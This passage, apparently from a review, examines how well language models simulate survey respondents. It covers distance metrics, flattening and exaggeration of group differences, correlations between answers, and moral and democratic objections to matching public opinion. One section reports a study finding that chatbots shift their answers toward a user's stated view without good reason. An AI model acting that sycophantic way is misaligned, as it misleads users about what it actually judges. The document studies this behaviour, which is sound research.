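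These percentages partly reflect how inaccurate the models were. The median comes from four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, including Llama 2 from 2023. The lowest error on the World Values Survey was 0.085, and a complete collapse of the differences between countries would amount to about a quarter of that. As models become more accurate, an ordinary distance reveals the loss of these differences more clearly.

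The researchers then generated 300 respondents per country in three ways. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the World Values Survey:

| What the prompt described | Jensen–Shannon divergence | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Only the country | 0.247 | 439% |
| A short persona, placed in the country and expanded | 0.123 | 61% |
| Detailed demographics, personality, beliefs and lifestyle | 0.085 | 27% |

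In six of the eight combinations of model and survey, the most detailed prompts had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers. But in all eight, they also flattened the differences between countries the most, with CDP between 14% and 59%. Prompts that named only the country exaggerated the differences every time, with CDP between 184% and 501%. A researcher who chose prompts by their average divergence would therefore usually have picked the ones that made countries most alike.

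The design of the detailed personas may explain much of the flattening. Their attributes came from the same list for every country, so a simulated Indian and a simulated Australian were equally likely to have a given religion or income. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that differences between real national surveys can come from translation, timing or the mix of respondents as well as culture. They used only English prompts. For Llama 2 on the personality questionnaire, the flattening was within sampling error.

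CDP also measures only the size of differences, not their direction. If the two groups at the start of this section were countries, the model that reversed them would have a CDP of 100%. Chae and colleagues suggest adding a check on whether the simulated countries are in the right order.

### Predicting people from their demographics

*When Synthetic Users Fail* compares the same simulated answers with those of the whole population, individual respondents and demographic groups. It uses ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which cover 63 countries. The models are Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

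For each question, the researchers selected about 100 real respondents and described their demographics to the model. For Americans, these were age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The researchers then asked the model for either that person's answer or the probability of each possible answer.

The probabilities worked well at the population level. Combined over respondents, they closely matched the answers to US questions, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023, as reported earlier. On the World Values Survey, the divergence was between 0.037 and 0.046 for three of the models. The fourth, the smaller Llama, gave invalid output 85% of the time.

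For individuals, the researchers mainly compared the models with a demographic lookup, which returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. They built the lookup from half of the survey respondents and tested it on the other half. On US questions, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time and the best model only matched it, while a logistic regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup was right 38.8% of the time, while models giving single answers were right between 17.0% and 24.9% of the time.

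Accuracy is a harsh test on a ten-point scale, and it ignores how confident a prediction was. The researchers therefore also used two scores for probabilities. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual answer. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both, and both are proper, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating its true beliefs. The lookup's score on the same people is in brackets:

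| Model | US log-loss | US Brier | World log-loss | World Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 (0.81) | 0.52 (0.50) | 1.76 (1.70) | 0.80 (0.71) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 (0.81) | 0.52 (0.50) | 1.88 (1.85) | 0.81 (0.74) |
| Llama 8B | 1.03 (0.80) | 0.62 (0.50) | 2.26 (1.85) | 0.89 (0.73) |
| Llama 70B | 0.86 (0.81) | 0.53 (0.50) | 1.94 (1.85) | 0.82 (0.74) |

No model beat the lookup on any of these scores, but some of the gaps are small. A log-loss of 0.84 means a typical probability of 43% on the person's actual answer, and 0.81 means 44%. The lookup also used thousands of real answers to each question, which nobody has for a new question. The result shows that these models add nothing to existing data about the same question, but it doesn't show that they contain no information about individuals.

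A model can match the population closely and still have no advantage at predicting individuals. The marginal baseline, for example, would match the population perfectly while predicting the same distribution of answers for every American.

The models did distinguish between people, but they relied too heavily on demographics. To measure this, the researchers calculated η² (eta-squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

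η² = variation between groups / total variation.

η² is 0 if the groups have the same average answer and 1 if you can tell someone's exact answer from their group. The stereotyping index is the model's η² minus the human η², so a positive value means group membership predicts the model's answers better than it predicts people's.

Suppose two equal groups answer "yes" 55% and 45% of the time, while a model gives 90% and 10%. The overall share is 50% for both the people and the model, so the population match is perfect. But group membership explains 1% of the variation in people's answers and 64% in the model's, which gives a stereotyping index of 0.63.

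On political questions, the models' answers depend far more on political views than people's answers do. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures are about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models.

Most effects were much smaller, with median index values of 0.03 to 0.10 on US questions. Chance may account for part of them, because the human η² comes from the full survey but the model's comes from about 100 people per question. With seven political categories and 100 people, group membership would appear to explain about 6% of the variation even if it had no effect, which is too little to account for a figure of 67%.

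The researchers also repeated the analysis with Cramér's V, a measure of association that doesn't treat the answers as numbers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the exaggeration was statistically clear in 22 of 40 US comparisons and 23 of 32 in the World Values Survey. When asked for probabilities, Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller, less capable Haiku, with a higher median index on both surveys.

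Errors like these could mislead someone who uses simulated respondents to choose which group to target. In Sonnet's single answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap on US questions and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Sonnet placed the wrong group highest in 50% of cases on the US questions and 72% on the World Values Survey. On whether people should provide for themselves or the government should take more responsibility, the gap between education levels was less than 5 percentage points among real people and 74 points in the model's answers. Small samples also exaggerate gaps between the highest and lowest groups, so the medians are less certain than the finding from this extreme case.

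### Why models can both flatten and caricature

Reports of flattening and caricature can both be true because they often describe different kinds of variation. A model can understate the differences among people within a group while overstating the differences between groups.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the demographics, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. In all seven combinations of model and survey that they report, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the human gap, while the spread of answers within each party was only 0.41 to 0.91 of the human spread. The 2.2 and 0.41 figures both came from the newest commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol.

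Both errors raise the stereotyping index. Suppose two groups have averages of 2.8 and 3.2 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Group membership then explains about 4% of the variation. If a model's answers match both averages but have a standard deviation of only 0.4 within each group, group membership explains 20%. The index would indicate stereotyping even though the model had not exaggerated the difference between the group averages.

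CDP has the same property. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say "yes". A model that always gives the majority's answer would say "yes" every time for the first country and "no" every time for the second, so the divergence between its answers for the two countries would be more than 40 times the divergence between the human answers. This probably explains much of the caricature under country-only prompts, which told the model to answer as an average person from a given country. The detailed personas added variety within countries, but that variety was unrelated to the country, so the differences between countries shrank.

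*When Synthetic Users Fail* reports exaggerated links between demographic facts and people's opinions, using prompts that gave the model a few of those facts and little else to base an answer on. This is consistent with the flattening that Chae and colleagues found, because their descriptions were much longer. Adding detail to a persona can reduce the exaggeration but cause flattening, so a researcher has to measure variation within and between groups separately.

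### Combinations of views

Even a perfect match on every question and for every group can miss how opinions go together. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, give the example of life satisfaction and happiness, which often occur in the same people. Suppose 60% of people are satisfied with their lives and 60% are happy, and two models match both figures exactly:

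| Combination | People | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and happy | 50% | 36% | 60% |
| Satisfied but not happy | 10% | 24% | 0% |
| Happy but not satisfied | 10% | 24% | 0% |
| Neither | 30% | 16% | 40% |
| Correlation between the answers | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |

Model E answers each question independently, so its simulated people are no more likely to be happy if they are satisfied. Model F makes everyone's answers perfectly consistent. Both match the public on each question, so the usual metrics, which compare one question at a time, give both a distance of 0. But a health service using them to estimate how many people are neither satisfied nor happy would get about half the true figure from E and a figure a third too high from F.

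Real methods make both mistakes. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on single questions from an international survey of teachers, then sampled the answers independently. They checked the results with Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people answer a set of related questions. In countries outside the training data, the Jensen–Shannon error on single questions was only 0.012, but the average error in alpha was 0.772 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. A large error in alpha is almost inevitable when answers are sampled independently, as in Model E.

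Their own method uses a second model trained on complete questionnaires, so each answer can depend on the same person's earlier ones. It generates whole questionnaires, then adjusts how often each one is selected until the share for every answer matches the first model's estimates. The single-question error was again 0.012, but the error in alpha fell to 0.003. The two methods therefore scored the same on the usual kind of metric but differed greatly in how coherent their simulated teachers' answers were.

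Personas tend to have the opposite fault, as in Model F. Bang and colleagues found that opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' healthcare, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated in simulated respondents as in people. After they adjusted the answers so that the overall shares matched the human ones on every question, the correlations in one survey were still about 1.5 to 2.4 times as strong as in people.

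Libovický proposed a measure for this kind of error, the self-correlation distance. He had each model answer the World Values Survey questionnaire repeatedly, each time in a single conversation, and treated each conversation as one respondent. He then calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, first across the conversations and then across real people. The self-correlation distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between these two tables of correlations.

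Libovický got the closest match to Americans on individual questions by having Mistral's model reason first and then sampling its answers. The mean squared difference was 0.022, about the same as between some Western countries. But the model's self-correlation distance was 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between countries, and its answers were more strongly correlated overall than people's. LLaMA 3, used in the same way, matched individual questions less well but had a smaller self-correlation distance of 1.29.

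The models were small, and the conversations did not represent people with different backgrounds. An early answer may have influenced later ones because it was still in the conversation. The comparison still shows that a model can resemble a population on each question without reproducing the links between that population's opinions.

Measures of correlation also have a weakness, because random answers can improve the score. Bang and colleagues drew answers at random from each party's real shares, without using a language model. The error in correlations was 1.97, lower than the 2.64 for demographic personas from Google's Gemma 4, even after they adjusted the personas to match the same shares. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10. The random draws did better only because their weak correlations were closer to the truth than Gemma's overly strong ones.

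Bang and colleagues therefore also checked whether simulated people gave the same answer when asked again. Real respondents moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases after ten days. With Qwen, the rate was between 14.9% and 18.1% when personas were varied in the usual ways. It was 7.4%, with a similar error in correlations, when personas had lasting differences, such as their interest in politics or disagreements with their own party. The results for GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed.

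*Beyond Marginal Distributions* found that improving the match on single questions need not improve the match on correlations between questions. A model fine-tuned on text from ten demographic groups matched their World Values Survey answers better than persona prompts did. But the persona prompts were slightly better at reproducing which answers rise and fall together across groups. Their simulated pattern had a correlation of 0.158 with the real one, compared with 0.090 for the fine-tuned model. Both were far below the 0.999 correlation between two halves of the real survey. The fine-tuned model was closer on the average size of the correlations, so neither method was clearly better.

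In a test of 37 models, even the best did no better than a Gaussian copula, a fairly simple statistical method that reproduces each question's answer distribution and the correlations between questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a 68-question survey of 263 Lithuanian employees and combined six aspects of similarity, including answer distributions and correlations, into one score. The best model scored 0.81, the copula 0.82, and real answers 0.89. Like the demographic lookup, the copula needed other people's answers to the same survey.

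### When an accurate total is enough

Some uses don't require this detail. A newspaper that wants the national share for one question needs that share to be right, whether or not the model can predict any particular reader's answer. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, argue that researchers should test a simulated sample for the properties its intended use requires. They distinguish accurate predictions for individuals, a realistic distribution of answers, and realistic relationships between answers and characteristics such as age or country.

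Their test on European attitudes to AI shows why the first two can conflict. Random forest, a standard statistical method trained on the survey's answers, predicted individuals' general attitudes best. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with their actual answers, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini, which had no such training. But the random forest's predictions had less than half the spread of people's answers, because the safest guess for each person is close to the average for similar people. GPT-4.1 mini's predictions had 85% of the human spread, and their Wasserstein distance from the overall distribution was about half that of the random forest's (0.119 compared with 0.229).

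The weaker predictor is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a realistic distribution. Some of the models also put age and education groups in roughly the right order, and D'Ecclesiis and colleagues call the overall picture "cautiously constructive". The results were worse for specific uses of AI at work, where all four language models overstated people's negativity by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a four-point scale.

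Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė make a similar distinction. A pilot study may need only the direction of an effect, which the models often got right, but replacing human respondents requires everything to be right at once. Their own results show why replacement is risky. Seven indirect effects, in which one factor influences another through a third, were not statistically significant among the real employees, but four of them were significant in the simulated data.

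The defence is strongest when the model is used only to estimate a total for the same population that the researcher checked. It weakens if the mix of groups changes. In the example at the start of this section, the reversed model was exactly right for a population split evenly between the two groups. Suppose a pollster uses it for an election in which 70% of voters come from the first group. The true share is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, but the model gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38%. The model is off by 24 percentage points and predicts the wrong majority, although neither group has changed its opinions.

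## Can these metrics tell a moral view from a prejudice or a mistake?

The standard distances compare two lists of percentages and don't depend on what the answer options mean. The calculation is the same whether the options are brands of noodles or opinions about torture.

### Swapping the labels

Suppose a survey asks about cruelty to prisoners, and the options are "acceptable" and "wrong". If we swap the two labels in both the human and the model distributions, each pair of probabilities, P(i) and Q(i), stays together but moves to the other label. Total variation distance adds up |P(i) − Q(i)| over the options, so the swap only reorders the terms and the total doesn't change.

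Each term of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, P(i) × log [P(i) / Q(i)], also uses only one option's pair of numbers, so the same argument applies. Jensen–Shannon divergence adds each option's midpoint, which is the average of that same pair and moves with it. The proof works for any number of options and any reshuffling of their names. It also covers the distance from a uniform distribution, so SimBench's score stays the same.

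Wasserstein distance depends on the order of the options, but reversing the whole scale leaves it unchanged, so it measures how far apart two answers are but not which end of the scale is better. On the reversed scale, the cumulative share of the first i options is 1 minus the cumulative share of the first N − i options on the original. Subtracting the model's figure from the human one cancels the 1s and leaves gaps of the same size in the opposite order. For P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the gaps are 0.2 and 0 on the original scale and 0 and 0.2 on the reversed one.

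If people split 50–50 on cruelty, swapping the labels leaves the human distribution as it was and turns a model that leans 70–30 towards cruelty into one that leans 70–30 towards kindness. Both models must therefore get the same score. When people lean one way, some distances even favour the crueller model:

| People who say "wrong" | Model says "wrong" | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon, bits | KL from P to Q, bits |
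|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.108 | infinite |
| 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.13 |

In the last two rows, one model never approves of cruelty and the other approves of it twice as often as people do. Total variation gives them the same score, and the other two measures give the second model a better score.

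The researcher still has the wording of the options and can see which way a model leans. The calculation loses that information only when it averages the absolute values of the gaps.

Averaging can also hide a serious error. Suppose a survey has 99 questions about holiday habits and one about torture. A model that is 0.02 from the public on each holiday question and 0.70 away on the torture question has an average distance of about 0.027, so it scores better than a model that is 0.03 away on every question. Giving the torture question more weight would reverse this result, but it would also increase the penalty for a model that opposes torture more firmly than the public does.

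These metrics also don't measure the reasons behind answers. If 70% of people and 70% of a model's replies are against a new prison, the distance is zero, even if the people object to harsh treatment and the model's replies give the cost as the reason.

### The same split can call for different responses

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, describes several pairs of people who disagree and asks what an AI system that makes decisions for them should do. Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. This is a question of fact, so their beliefs are evidence about the answer, and a system that already has the correct answer need not give weight to Alice's mistake. Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. Neither is wrong, so the system should look for a fair compromise.

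Emma thinks that she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they don't. Robinson argues that it isn't obvious how a system should handle this disagreement. It could apply a moral theory or a principle that both accept. It could look for a compromise, for example by voting. Or it could treat their judgements as evidence about what is right. Suppose it takes the last approach and gives each view a probability of 0.5. If ignoring a real duty would be very bad and giving the money away unnecessarily only mildly bad, the system might advise them to donate, to be safe.

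All three pairs are split 50–50, but the sensible response is to check the opening hours in the first case, negotiate in the second, and perhaps donate in the third. A system that gives each answer half the time gets a perfect score on a distribution-matching metric in all three.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) also asks whether a 70–30 split among annotators tells us anything about how a machine should act. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) similarly argues from economics that a society's preferences can guide a system only where people broadly agree. On that view, a 50–50 split doesn't justify having the system choose at random.

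### Prejudice, error and the single reply

Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model that matches a population will also repeat its prejudices. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* gives an example from a large study of dilemmas about self-driving cars, in which most participants preferred the car to hit overweight people rather than athletes. Knowing about this preference is useful, but few people would want a car to act on it.

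SimBench's best model scored well below zero on dilemmas of this kind. The researchers had asked it to predict people's answers, so the low score shows poor prediction. If they had asked for its own decision, the same score might have come from a refusal to rank people by weight.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that mirroring a population may amplify its biases. A perfect match doesn't by itself amplify a prejudice, since one held by 10% of people appears in 10% of replies. Amplification requires something else, such as users who trust a chatbot more than they would a neighbour. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises an objection that doesn't depend on amplification. Inequality and exclusion help shape what people believe, so copying those beliefs can preserve an injustice while looking neutral.

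People can also be wrong about facts. Wagner and Abend use the example of whether Earth is flat or round. Their shares, based on a 2022 survey of American adults, are 80% round, 10% flat and 10% unsure. A model that always says "round" has a total variation distance of 0.20 from this distribution. A model that says "flat" in 20% of its replies, twice as often as people do, gets a better score, with a distance of 0.10.

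Wagner and Abend recommend a reply saying that most people believe Earth is round and a minority believe it is flat despite the scientific evidence. This reports both opinions without asserting the false one. A model that samples from the survey shares would instead tell about one user in ten, with full confidence, that Earth is flat.

This objection also applies to moral questions, even if there are no moral facts. A person may favour longer prison sentences because they believe crime is rising when it is falling. The survey records only the answer, so P combines differences in values with mistakes about the world.

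Wagner and Abend add that sampling is a poor way to show disagreement even if every opinion is legitimate, because each reply contains only one position. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) extends this point to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. If a representative sample of people each state their view and the model agrees with all of them, its answers match the population exactly, but nobody has encountered an opinion other than their own.

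The usual metrics wouldn't reveal whether a model shifts its answer towards a user's opinion, because researchers normally ask the survey question without giving one. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 cases and GPT-4o on 100, using contested moral and political claims. Both models tended to move towards the user's view, and both did poorly on whether they changed position for good reasons. The team presents this as a small illustration, but the argument doesn't depend on its size, since a model's answer to an isolated question doesn't show how it behaves once someone has disagreed with it.

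### Is the score only a description?

One reply to these objections is that a distance only describes a model and doesn't imply how the model should behave. A similar dispute took place over Delphi, a model trained on a large collection of people's moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced Delphi, distinguishes the claim that people think abandoning babies is bad from the claim that abandoning babies is bad. It presents Delphi as a model of the first kind of claim, and so as descriptive ethics.

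*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model that produces moral judgements is unavoidably normative, because a judgement states what ought to be the case. It adds that conflicting answers are expected in a description of people, but that a guide to conduct shouldn't contradict itself.

Each side is right about a different kind of output. The output "70% of people consider this act wrong" describes public opinion, and the distance measures its error. If the output to a user is "this act is wrong", it is a judgement, whatever data lie behind it.

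*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model three separate questions about an observer's dilemma: "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?" A survey of what people consider right is the wrong reference for the second question, because many people don't do what they think is right. It isn't obviously the right reference for the third either.

Defenders can add that values enter through the choice of questions, population and weights, so a researcher who dislikes the result should change those choices. Baum (2020) argues that any attempt to base a machine's ethics on society's views requires similar decisions about whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. In a distribution-matching study, the reference population determines whose views count, the survey measures them, and averaging combines them. Baum concludes that society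 has no single aggregate ethical view for a machine to follow.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's opinions can't replace moral reasoning and only moves it somewhere less visible. Their example of moral reasoning is a system deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, keeping the photograph wins by two to one. If it uses only the most decisive consideration for each option, both come out negative and neither wins. Both rules use the same facts and values, so choosing between them is a moral decision.

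The defenders are therefore right that values enter through the choice of questions, populations and weights, but those choices don't solve the problem of relabelling. Whatever the researcher chooses, the distances treat the two ends of a scale alike. To count an error towards cruelty as worse than an equal error towards kindness, the researcher has to decide which direction is cruel and penalise errors in that direction more. The score would then depend on an explicit moral judgement as well as on resemblance.

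### Who decides which views to exclude?

Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to a "window of reasonableness". Suppose 60% of people choose one answer, 30% another and 10% a harmful one. Removing the harmful answer and rescaling the rest gives a target of 66.7%, 33.3% and 0%. A model that hits this target still has a total variation distance of 0.10 from the survey. The researcher therefore has to score the model against the edited shares, which no longer describe the population.

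The window also needs a boundary. Sorensen and colleagues say an answer can count as reasonable if a significant part of the population would agree with it, although they also allow top-down limits, for example for safety. Popularity alone can't separate moral views from prejudices or mistakes. A threshold of 15% would exclude the belief that Earth is flat, but it would also exclude a humane opinion that only 10% of people hold so far, and it would keep a prejudice that 40% share.

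Someone has to decide which views fall inside the window, and defenders of plain matching can fairly ask who. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare leaving such decisions to experts in ethics with leaving them to the people affected. If we were certain which norms were correct, we could justify a system's limits by showing that they were right. We can't do this because reasonable people disagree, and are also unsure whether there is a single right answer. Democratic approaches try instead to justify the limits politically, as legitimate because everyone affected had a say.

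*Aligned with Whom?* points to limits based on rights as a partial answer. Rights already reflect some of what a society has settled and leave room for disagreement about the rest. Limits based on them would at least not depend on a developer's own taste. Robinson makes a similar case for starting from principles that people already share, but warns that people who accept the same principle soon disagree about what it implies.

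The lack of an obvious judge is a good reason to be cautious about excluding answers and to publish any exclusions, but a weaker reason to exclude nothing. A researcher who keeps every answer is still judging that the model should give each one as often as the public does. Excluding some answers, such as that the Earth is flat, requires evidence more than moral authority.

### The democratic case for proportional answers

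*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best formal argument for proportionality. It uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In its opening example, slightly more than half of a population prefers one reply and the rest prefer another. Simplified versions of two standard ways of training on human preferences then always give the majority's reply, so a tiny shift in opinion could make the model switch entirely to the other reply.

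Exact proportional matching avoids this. Social choice theorists call it random dictatorship, because it amounts to picking one person at random and following that person's first choice. It has four attractive properties, according to Kim and colleagues:

- An option never becomes less likely because people rank it higher.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule favours it.
- Each group's first choice gets a probability in line with the group's size.
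- A group can't push its favourite above its own share by misstating its preferences.

The two standard methods lack the last two properties.

Surveys that ask for one answer also have a practical advantage, because they give people's first choices directly. Developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of replies, which may not reveal anyone's first choice. Suppose half of one population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison is tied 50–50 in both populations, but A is the first choice of half the people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

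Proportionality can limit the harm from a prejudice that most people hold, but a majority rule is safer when only a minority hold it. If 51% of people hold a prejudice, a majority rule puts it in every reply, while a proportional rule puts it in 51% of them. If only 10% hold it, the majority rule removes it, while the proportional rule keeps it in 10% of replies.

The main weakness of this defence, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that it relies only on first choices. Suppose a user asks about a moral dilemma. Reply A condemns the act, B excuses it and C sets out both sides. Forty per cent of people rank the replies A, C, B, and another 40% rank them B, C, A. The remaining 20% put C first and split evenly between A and B for second place. Proportional matching produces A and B 40% of the time each and C only 20%, although 60% of people prefer C to A and 60% prefer C to B.

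Standard training on human feedback would favour C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof that, under ideal conditions, this training ranks replies as the Borda rule does. A reply's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. In the example, C scores 60% and the other two score 45% each. The rule rewards replies that many people can accept, but Halpern and colleagues point out that it can favour bland replies over distinctive ones, and that adding near-copies of a reply can change the result. Neither rule is simply the democratic one, and a survey that records one answer per person can't show which reply people would accept as a compromise.

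Another democratic argument relies on the wisdom of crowds. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time, as might happen with a shared prejudice. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never meet the theorem's original conditions, and that weaker versions would still need checking in each case. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and some people doubt that moral questions have one.

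Even where the theorem holds, it supports giving the majority's answer every time, not giving the minority's answer in proportion to its share. Robinson doubts that the theorem applies to ethics at all, since a vote on ethics might produce a "folk morality", just as a vote on physics would produce "folk physics".

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that a democratic process can make decisions about AI legitimate because people have actively endorsed them. Respondents to an opinion poll have given no such endorsement, since they were asked what they think about abortion or immigration and not what a chatbot should tell other people. Some might hold a firm opinion and still want the chatbot to present several. Researchers could ask people directly what they want chatbots to say, and the answers would be a better democratic basis for a target than existing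 polls are.

Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that collecting crowd judgements, training on human feedback and training on a written list of principles all fail to justify a model's answers to controversial moral questions, because they provide neither good evidence that the answers are right nor political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these methods only put norms into a system, and that either experts or the public could choose the norms. The same is true of training a model to match P, so the choice of P needs a defence even if the technique is sound.

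Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public will be enough alone. In one arrangement they describe, the public names the considerations that matter, and experts add missing ones or veto some. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns against treating a rule for combining preferences as the standard of what is right. It questions whether all moral judgements should count equally, and mentions the option of giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly when disagreement is serious. A proportional rule can't do this, because it counts a mild preference and a grave objection as one answer each.

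Keeping minority judgements in the training data doesn't have to make a model more harmful. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts, and trained seven models on the ratings. Raters disagreed about 85% of the replies. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. Part of the gain may have come from having more data, since each reply had about three ratings and a majority vote leaves only one. The models learned from disagreement about which replies are toxic, so the result supports listening to minorities when deciding what counts as harm. The study didn't train models to voice each opinion as often as people hold it.

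### Moral judgements from an online forum

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) applies distribution matching directly to moral questions. Its data come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers began with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as neutral descriptions. To reduce the risk that models had memorised the verdicts, they kept only the 7.2% that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, about 32 per dilemma. Each judgement has a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a written reason.

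Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The measure was the absolute difference between the share of people who said "acceptable" and the share of model replies that did, which is the total variation distance when there are only two options. The three OpenAI models were off by 23 to 25 percentage points on average and the other seven by 29 to 34. A panel that combined the models' answers did best, at 22 points.

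The models' verdicts were close to the forum's when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly divided, the OpenAI models were off by about 34 points and the panel by about 30. Even the best models often settled on one verdict for these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into five bands of almost equal size, according to how many commenters shared the majority's verdict (50–60%, 60–70% and so on). If the dilemmas are spread evenly within each band, a model that always gave 50–50, like a coin flip, would be off by about 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 points, which averages 25. By this estimate, the OpenAI models did about as well overall as a coin flip, and the other seven did worse. The models' answers clearly reflected people's judgements to some extent, since they did well on the dilemmas where a coin flip does badly, but they lost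 that advantage by being too uniform on the divisive ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's replies more random, reduced the gap for every model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell from 41 points to 29.

Because of the relabelling problem, the gap can't show whether a model's moral judgement is good. On an evenly divided dilemma, a model that says "acceptable" 84% of the time and one that says it 16% of the time are both off by 34 points. But the first tends to excuse people and the second to condemn them, so someone asking whether they owe a friend an apology would usually get opposite answers. We know the models leaned towards "acceptable" only because the researchers also looked at the verdicts.

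Agreement with the forum isn't proof of good judgement either. Its users are comfortable discussing private matters in public, as Russo and colleagues acknowledge, and can read one another's verdicts before posting. If 95% of them call an act acceptable and a model does so 60% of the time, the model's answers may reflect a misreading of the situation or a consideration that the users missed. The study does show how well the models reproduced this community's verdicts, and that they did worst on the dilemmas where people are most likely to want advice.

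Russo and colleagues used a language model to identify the values in the written reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts, and grouped these values into 60 categories. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both groups, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up only 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's. A model could therefore give the same verdicts as the forum for a much narrower set of reasons, and comparing only the verdicts would miss this.

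The researchers then tried to widen that set. For each reply, they gave the model a few values drawn at random, in proportion to how often commenters had appealed to them on similar topics. This cut the average gap in verdicts from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. A coin flip would also be off by about 5 points on those dilemmas, so that result alone could come from more random answers. Across all dilemmas, though, a coin flip would be off by 25 points rather than 8, so the models still agreed with the forum where its users agreed with one another. The method might work less well for another community because the values came from the forum's own comments.

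More varied reasons aren't always better. Compared with the models, people most disproportionately mentioned inclusivity, followed by convenience. A model that appealed to convenience more often would look more like the forum, but its moral advice might be no better. The forum's variety also came from dozens of commenters, whereas a person who consults a chatbot usually reads one reply. Russo and colleagues accept that this limits their approach, and suggest that a single reply could combine several moral perspectives.

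## What does the theory of proper scoring rules say about these metrics?

Moral objections aside, if we only want an accurate estimate of what people think, the best score should go to a model whose distribution equals the public's. Total variation, Wasserstein, Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler all give that model the best score if researchers know the public's distribution exactly. But a survey reaches only a sample of the public, and when the sample is small, a model can often lower its expected distance under the first three by exaggerating the majority.

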